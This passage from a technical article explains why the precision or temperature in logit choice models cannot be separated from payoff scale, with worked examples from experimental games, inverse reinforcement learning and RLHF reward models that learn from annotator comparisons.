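Multiplying all payoffs by $c$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so choices do not change. An analyst who rescales every game so that its largest prize is 1 and keeps the same $\lambda$ implicitly assumes this rule.

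Under contextual utility, adding a constant to every payoff has no effect either. Friedman proved that no response rule based only on expected payoffs can be unaffected by both changes, but the proof does not cover contextual utility, which also uses the best and worst possible outcomes. The Luce power rule, by contrast, is unaffected by scale but is affected by an added constant.

An experiment could test contextual utility by changing the range of payoffs without changing the incentives. If a computer plays L 31.3% of the time in Game A, U is worth 2.13 more than D to Row. Row's payoffs run from 0 to 9, so with a contextual precision of 9, Row should play U 89% of the time. Suppose Row now gets 5 extra units whenever the computer plays L, whichever action Row takes. The difference between U and D is still 2.13, so ordinary logit predicts no change. But payoffs now run from 0 to 14, so contextual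 utility predicts that Row will play U only 80% of the time.

### One precision fitted to a mixture of people

Everyone's $\lambda$ can stay constant while the fitted one falls. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, studies what happens when people follow logit rules with different precisions and an analyst fits a single one. For two actions whose payoffs differ by $\Delta$, the fitted value is

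$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{\bar P}{1-\bar P},$$

where $\bar P$ is the average probability of choosing the better action. Golman proves that $\hat\lambda$ is always below the average of the true precisions unless everyone has the same one. It approaches that average as the payoff difference shrinks to zero, and approaches the *smallest* precision in the population as the difference grows.

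Precision estimates change with the stakes because extra precision has diminishing returns. Someone who chooses correctly 99% of the time can hardly improve, so very precise people cannot offset the mistakes of careless ones. At high stakes, nearly all mistakes come from the least precise people, so those people determine the estimate.

Suppose half the population has a precision of 0.5 per dollar and the other half has 2, for an average of 1.25.

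| Payoff difference | Careless half chooses better action | Precise half | Everyone | Fitted $\lambda$ per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.10 | 51.2% | 55.0% | 53.1% | 1.25 |
| \$1 | 62.2% | 88.1% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| \$4 | 88.1% | nearly 100% | 94.0% | 0.69 |
| \$40 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.52 |

Raising the stakes from \$1 to \$4 cuts the fitted precision by more than a third, although nobody has become less precise. An analyst who ignored the mixture and applied the formula for curved utility would report $r+h=0.34$, even though $r$ and $h$ are both zero.

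More extreme mixtures can produce much larger changes. Golman takes an old experiment in which 90% of subjects chose the better of two actions, with a payoff difference of 1. The fitted precision is $\ln 9\approx2.2$. The same 90% could come from a population in which half the subjects have a precision of 1.39 and half have a precision of 461. If that population played for a hundredth of the stakes, the fitted precision would be about 108. An estimate from one stake level is therefore of very little use for predicting the estimate at another unless the analyst knows how varied the population is.

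The proof covers symmetric games with two actions. With more actions, Golman found the same downward bias in 93% of about 8,000 simulations, and the fitted precision averaged 85% of the true mean.

A mixture of constant precisions is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the Caltech results. When McKelvey and colleagues allowed precision to vary between players, their estimate of the distribution's centre still fell fourfold. The 18-fold fall in the simpler online game is also hard to explain this way. Because $\hat\lambda$ cannot drop below the smallest precision in the population, some participants would have to be almost indifferent to the money.

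A mixture of payoff scales would produce the same choices as a mixture of precisions. The half that appears more precise could have the same precision as the others but value a dollar four times as much. At every stake level, they would choose as if they were four times as precise.

### Matching explanations to data

The explanations can also operate together, and any effect an analyst leaves out will appear in the estimate of $h$. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own when all payoffs are multiplied by $c>1$, and which data would help distinguish it from the others.

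| Explanation | Effective precision | Diagnostic data |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | Grows by $c^{1-r}$ | An $r$ estimated from unequal prizes or lottery choices at one stake level should predict the change at another. |
| Precision chosen at a cost | Grows, at a rate that depends on the cost | Decision times should rise with a player's own stakes, and a tight time limit should weaken the effect of stakes. |
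| Precision limited by unstable learning | Stays the same | Early rounds should be noisier than late ones, and experienced players should come closer to Nash equilibrium in games where play settles down. |
| Noisy beliefs | No payoff precision; play stays the same | Stated beliefs should vary, choices should be best responses to them, and players should avoid dominated actions at any stakes. |
| Contextual utility | Stays the same | Widening the range of payoffs without changing the differences between actions should make choices noisier. |
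| Mixture of fixed precisions | Grows by $c$ for each person, but by less in a single fit | Repeated choices by the same people at both stake levels should give each person a constant $\lambda$. |

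## The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses machine learning to infer what an agent wants from how it behaves over time. The agent may be a driver choosing routes or a person showing a robot how to clear a table. The scale problem arises here even with a single agent, because researchers usually assume that the agent follows a version of the logit rule.

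In each period the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The analyst observes the policy and tries to recover the reward function $r$.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates the same kind of model. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

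### Two models of a noisy agent

An agent who looks ahead compares the long-run values of actions, not just their immediate rewards. The optimal value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of behaving perfectly afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

A *Boltzmann-rational* agent applies the logit rule to these values, so the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ is $1/\lambda$. Some papers use "temperature" for the precision, the parameter that multiplies the values.

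A Boltzmann-rational agent makes errors now but plans as if it will make none later. The *maximum-entropy* policy removes this inconsistency by applying the logit rule to "soft" values, which satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\;\tau\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}.$$

The logarithmic term replaces the maximum and approaches it as $\tau$ goes to zero. Both derivations of the logit rule described earlier lead to this equation. Economists start from extreme-value errors, while machine-learning researchers start from a reward for the entropy of the agent's choice. Rawat and Rust show that both approaches give the same choice probabilities.

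A courier can either do a local job worth 1 and finish, or drive to a depot for no reward today. At the depot tomorrow, the courier can choose a job worth 2 or one worth nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, the optimal value of driving is $0.9\times2=1.8$, compared with 1 for the local job. At a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational courier therefore drives 69.0% of the time.

For a maximum-entropy courier, being at the depot is worth $\ln(e^2+e^0)\approx2.13$. This is more than 2 because the courier will choose between the jobs after seeing tomorrow's errors, which may be real but unrecorded advantages of one job or the other. Driving is then worth 1.91, and the courier drives 71.4% of the time.

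### The scale proof for one agent

Multiplying all rewards by $c>0$ multiplies all optimal values by $c$. If $Q^*$ satisfies the equation for optimal values with the old rewards, $cQ^*$ satisfies it with the new ones, because the maximum of $cQ^*$ is $c$ times the maximum of $Q^*$. The equation has only one solution, so $cQ^*$ gives the new optimal values. Multiplying the temperature $\tau$ by $c$ as well leaves $Q^*/\tau$, and therefore the Boltzmann-rational policy, unchanged.

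In the soft Bellman equation the temperature also affects the values themselves, so we have to change both together. Replacing $\tau$ with $c\tau$ and $Q$ with $cQ$ turns the logarithmic term into

$$c\tau\ln\sum_{a'}e^{cQ(s',a')/(c\tau)}=c\left(\tau\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}\right).$$

Every term on the right-hand side is now $c$ times its old value, so $cQ$ solves the new equation. This solution is also unique, and $cQ/(c\tau)=Q/\tau$, so the maximum-entropy policy stays the same.

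| Local job, good depot job | Temperature | Drives, Boltzmann-rational | Drives, maximum-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| 10, 20 | 10 | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| 10, 20 | 1 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The courier's choices at the depot cannot distinguish the two rows, because the odds of choosing the good job are $e^{2/1} = e^2$ in the first and $e^{20/10} = e^2$ in the second.

### What the policy reveals when the temperature is known

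Even with a known temperature, several reward functions can produce the same policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies each determine the reward function up to the same two kinds of change.

One is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains the discounted potential on entering a state and loses the full potential on leaving. If the depot has a potential of 1 and all other potentials are zero, the reward for driving there rises from 0 to 0.9, and the rewards for the depot jobs fall from 2 and 0 to 1 and −1. Driving is still worth $0.9+0.9\times1=1.8$, so the courier behaves exactly as before.

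The other is *redistribution over next states*, which matters only if a reward can depend on where the agent ends up. Suppose the courier arrives at the depot early half the time and late half the time, and the timing affects nothing else. A bonus of 3 for arriving early and a penalty of 3 for arriving late cancel on average, so we cannot tell from the courier's choices whether they exist.

An unknown temperature adds only a positive scale factor to the ambiguity. If rewards $r_1$ with precision $\lambda_1$ produce the same policy as rewards $r_2$ with precision $\lambda_2$, then by the scale proof, $\lambda_1r_1$ and $\lambda_2r_2$ both produce that policy at a precision of 1. By the theorem for a known temperature, these two reward functions differ only by shaping and redistribution. Dividing by $\lambda_2$ shows that $r_2$ equals $(\lambda_1/\lambda_2)r_1$, up to shaping and redistribution.

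Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that if an analyst with unlimited data assumes the wrong temperature, the learned reward is off by a constant factor but still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where it was learned. They proved that a wrong temperature is the only error in either noisy model that always preserves this ranking.

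Confusing the two models can change which action looks best. Suppose the local job is worth 1.85 to a maximum-entropy courier. A perfect planner would take the job, because driving has an optimal value of 1.8. But the soft value of driving is 1.91, so the courier drives 51.6% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the local job is worth less than 1.8 and that driving is optimal.

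These theorems also assume that the agent discounts by a constant factor each period, whereas people often put extra weight on immediate rewards. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that observing agents with other kinds of discounting does not generally provide enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, which is a more serious problem for IRL than an unknown scale.

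### New environments and known rewards

Observing the same agent in a new environment can rule out potential shaping, because the shaping terms cancel only for the original discount factor and transition probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this for maximum-entropy agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. An analyst who observes behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the condition on the environments "value-distinguishing". It ensures that only a constant potential could explain the behaviour in both.

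Neither kind of variation reveals the scale. The table shows what three explanations of the Boltzmann-rational courier's behaviour at $\gamma=0.9$ predict if the discount factor drops to 0.4, perhaps because depot jobs now often fall through.

| Drive, local job, depot jobs | Temperature | Drives at $\gamma=0.9$ | Drives at $\gamma=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 0 | 1 | 69.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.9, 1, 1 or −1 (shaped) | 1 | 69.0% | 57.4% |
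| 0, 10, 20 or 0 (multiplied by ten) | 10 | 69.0% | 45.0% |

Changing the discount factor rules out the shaped reward but not the reward that is ten times as large. No collection of environments can rule out the scaled reward, because the scale proof holds in each of them with the same $c$. The result of Cao and colleagues therefore requires a known temperature.

The table also shows why shaping can do more damage than a wrong scale. Multiplying the rewards by ten never changes the optimal policy in any environment, but an analyst who had settled on the shaped reward would recommend driving at $\gamma=0.4$, where the local job is the better choice. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that this risk is general. If the dynamics or the discount factor change even slightly, the learned reward may be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows.

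To find the scale, the analyst needs a reward component of known size, such as the added sums of money in the section on experimental design. Suppose the courier's jobs are really worth \$10 and \$20 and the temperature is \$10. A \$4 bonus for the local job lowers the frequency of driving from 69.0% to 59.9%, and the log odds from 0.8 to 0.4, so precision is 0.1 per dollar. Subtracting the log odds is enough here because the local job ends the episode. If the courier could return and earn the bonus again, the bonus would also raise the value of other actions that lead back to the same choice, and the analyst would have to solve the Bellman equation with and without it.

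Econometricians often assume a known reward for one "anchor" action in every state. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction in which readers who stop get zero reward from then on. Such anchors remove the freedom to add potentials, but they do not determine the temperature, even if their known values are not zero. With one anchor per state, there are exactly as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities, so some reward function fits perfectly at any assumed temperature. The analyst needs at least one more piece of information, such as the rewards for two actions that both end the episode.

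### Reversing the sign

So far we have assumed that the agent is trying to get more reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For each planner $p$ they define a reversed planner $-p$, which returns, for any reward function, the policy that $p$ would return for its negative. The pair $(-p,-R)$ produces exactly the same behaviour as $(p,R)$, so an analyst cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person is competently pursuing a goal or wants the opposite and systematically acts to prevent it.

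In the maximum-entropy model, this is the $c=-1$ case of the scale proof. If the rewards, temperature and values all change sign, the soft Bellman equation still holds and the policy stays the same. Researchers exclude this solution by requiring the temperature to be positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot reject the reversed explanation for being more complicated, because a program that encodes $(p,R)$ needs only a few extra instructions to produce $(-p,-R)$. Some explanations are simpler still, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero. Part of the argument is informal because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the result fails in languages built to favour one particular answer. But both pairs predict the same behaviour however we measure simplicity, and observing the person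 in more environments does not help tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann call positive rescaling unproblematic because it leaves the order of preferences unchanged. A sign error reverses that order, so a machine that maximized the reversed reward would seek the worst outcome. They conclude that the analyst must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan. A positive temperature is one such assumption, which is usually easy to defend but cannot be derived from the behaviour.

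### When a wrong temperature matters

The temperature does not matter if the analyst only wants the optimal policy for the learned reward, has plenty of data, and has an otherwise correct model. For instance, choosing the best route for a traveller requires only the relative importance of factors such as time and distance.

The scale matters when someone combines the learned reward with an amount that has its own units. Suppose a city introduces a \$5 toll on the road to the depot. With jobs worth \$10 and \$20, the courier should still drive, since $18-5=13$ is more than 10. An analyst who assumed a temperature of \$1 would have estimated the jobs at \$1 and \$2, and would advise the courier never to drive.

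Predictions of noisy behaviour are correct only if the *ratio* of reward to temperature is right. An analyst who uses the estimated rewards with the \$1 temperature assumed in estimating them will correctly predict behaviour without the toll. Combining those rewards with a \$10 temperature from another study would change the predicted frequency of driving from 69% to 52%.

### Experiments with assumed and fitted precision

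Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much the assumed precision matters when data are scarce. Earlier work had usually fixed it at 1 or some other value. In their simulations, a robot on a grid of coloured cells had to infer the value of each colour from a simulated person, who gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes or stopped the robot partway.

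In a calibration phase, the robot estimated the person's precision from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. It then received five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward. When the person was very noisy, the fitted precision led to much better decisions than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating precision did more harm than underestimating it.

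For example, suppose the robot knows that one of two routes is better by exactly 1 unit, but not which, and sees a person choose between them five times. A person with a precision of 0.2 chooses the better route 55% of the time, so most of the five choices will favour the worse route about 41% of the time. If three of the five do, a robot that assumes the correct precision assigns that route a 55% probability of being better. A robot that assumes a precision of 5 assigns it a probability of over 99%, and so has little reason to ask another question.

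These results are consistent with the theorem that a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size. Ghosal and colleagues' robot chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions after seeing very little feedback, and a finite list cannot include every rescaling of a reward. When a prior limits the size of rewards, the assumed precision affects what behaviour the model predicts.

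Precision also affects which type of feedback the robot should ask for. When the simulated person was equally precise in every type of feedback, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low precision and less informative at high precision. A very noisy demonstrator can take many uninformative routes, whereas the robot can choose a comparison that bears directly on the reward it is estimating.

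Fitting precision also helped with some simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism about good outcomes. In a study with seven human users, fitting precision improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give by using slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, where the users were close to optimal. Seven people are too few to say how large the benefit is in general.

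The calibration phase solves the scale problem by giving people a known reward, as laboratory experiments do with known payoffs. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this requires them to "incept" a goal into someone's head. A person asked to value red cells at 2 points may care less about those points than about a goal of their own. Calibration measures precision per point, so the analyst still has to assume that this precision carries over to the unknown reward.

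### Reward models trained on comparisons

Companies that train language models often learn a reward function from pairwise comparisons, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry model is the logit rule for two actions:

$$\ln\frac{P(y\text{ preferred})}{P(y'\text{ preferred})}=\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\tau}.$$

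The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard version, which omits the temperature and so implicitly sets it to 1. The learned rewards are then in units of the annotators' noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the temperature lowers an annotator's accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%. In one simulated environment, the paper's method for correcting a faulty reward function worked as well at a temperature of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2.

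Noise makes comparisons more informative when data are unlimited. The choices of an annotator who never makes mistakes show which response is better but not by how much. With logit noise, the frequency of mistakes also shows the size of the difference relative to $\tau$. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of all possible pieces of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward exactly, apart from rewards for impossible events. As before, they take the temperature as given, and their proof relies heavily on the noise being logit.

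#### The penalty in language-model training

After fitting the reward, developers train the language model to earn more of it, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) both describe this step, the latter for image-generating systems. The penalty is a weight $\kappa$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this objective is

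$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa},$$

which is a logit rule with $\kappa$ as its temperature.

Doubling the learned reward therefore has the same effect as halving $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, the trained model gives the better response 88% of the time if the reward gap is 1 and 98% of the time if the gap is 2. Developers who choose $\kappa$ by testing the trained model can correct for the reward's scale without knowing what that scale is. Those who reuse a value of $\kappa$ with a reward model trained on data from different annotators may get a much stronger or weaker penalty than they intended.

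#### Combining annotators

The scale matters more when annotators differ. Suppose Ana prefers $y$ to $y'$ by 1 unit and Ben prefers $y'$ to $y$ by 1 unit, but Ana's precision is 3 and Ben's is 1. Ana chooses $y$ 95% of the time and Ben 27% of the time, so $y$ wins 61% of the comparisons in the pooled data and gets the higher reward. If Ana is simply more careful, her opinion gets too much weight in the pooled model. But the same choices would result if both were equally precise and Ana cared three times as much, in which case an analyst might want to give her more weight.

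*PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate reward models for individual raters, describes the usual pooled model as fitting an average rater who matches no actual person. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives annotators different utilities but the same noise scale, so differences in how carefully they judge have to appear as differences in how much they value the responses. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the opposite approach, giving each annotator a separate precision, as common.

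Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and the reliability of each crowd worker together, and connect the task to matrix sensing, the recovery of a structured matrix from limited measurements. The structure is easy to see in the logit formula. If all workers share one reward function, worker $i$'s log odds on comparison $k$ are

$$L_{ik}=\lambda_i d_k,$$

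where $d_k$ is the reward difference between the two responses. Every worker's row of log odds is thus a multiple of the same list. The data can show that one worker is three times as precise as another, but multiplying every $\lambda_i$ by $c$ and dividing every $d_k$ by $c$ leaves the whole matrix unchanged.

Here $c$ can be negative too, which brings back the sign reversal. Suppose two workers have log odds of 0.5 and 1 on two comparisons, and a third has −0.5 and −1. Either the third worker or the other two may be answering perversely. An analyst who assumes that most workers try to answer correctly can determine the sign but not the scale.

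*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models precision as a function of information about the annotator and estimates it jointly with the reward. Precision can be zero for people who label at random and negative for those who label adversarially, and the model reduces to the standard one if everyone's precision is 1. Joint estimation can show which annotators are more precise than others if they all share the same reward function, but the overall level of precision still has to be set by convention.

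The model in *Labels have Human Values* (2026) estimates a temperature for each group of annotators with similar values, but also lets the reward depend on the group. If the reward function is flexible enough, it can offset any change in a group's temperature, so the choices alone cannot show whether one group is noisier or has weaker preferences.

Some researchers set the precisions in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a baseline in which all demonstrators share one reward and each has a fixed precision, which can depend on how suboptimal that person is declared to be. Because the reward is shared, one could use the data to check the ratios of these precisions, but not their common level.

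*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each *feature* of a task its own precision, which represents how much attention the demonstrator pays to it. This creates a scale problem for every feature, because someone who overlooks a fragile vase may move exactly like someone who does not care about it. The robot asks for new demonstrations with explicit instructions to attend to the neglected features, and the model assigns those features a high precision. Comparing the two sets of demonstrations can show that the person does care about the vase, if the person followed the instructions and the assigned precision is about right.

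### What changes in a game

In single-agent IRL, the transition probabilities do not depend on the agent's temperature, so the analyst can estimate them once and hold them fixed while fitting the reward. In a game, each player's environment includes the other players, whose behaviour depends on their own payoffs and precision.

Each player therefore adds another unknown scale that needs its own convention or known payoff, except in zero-sum games like those in Blind Inverse Game Theory.

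An opponent's noise also changes a player's expected payoffs. In Game A, for example, raising only Column's effective precision from 1 to 4 lowers Row's frequency of U from 89% to 69%. An IRL analyst who treats Column as a fixed part of the environment would still predict 89%. To predict the change, the analyst must solve for the new equilibrium. This requires both players' effective precisions, but not the separate values of precision and payoff scale that produce them.
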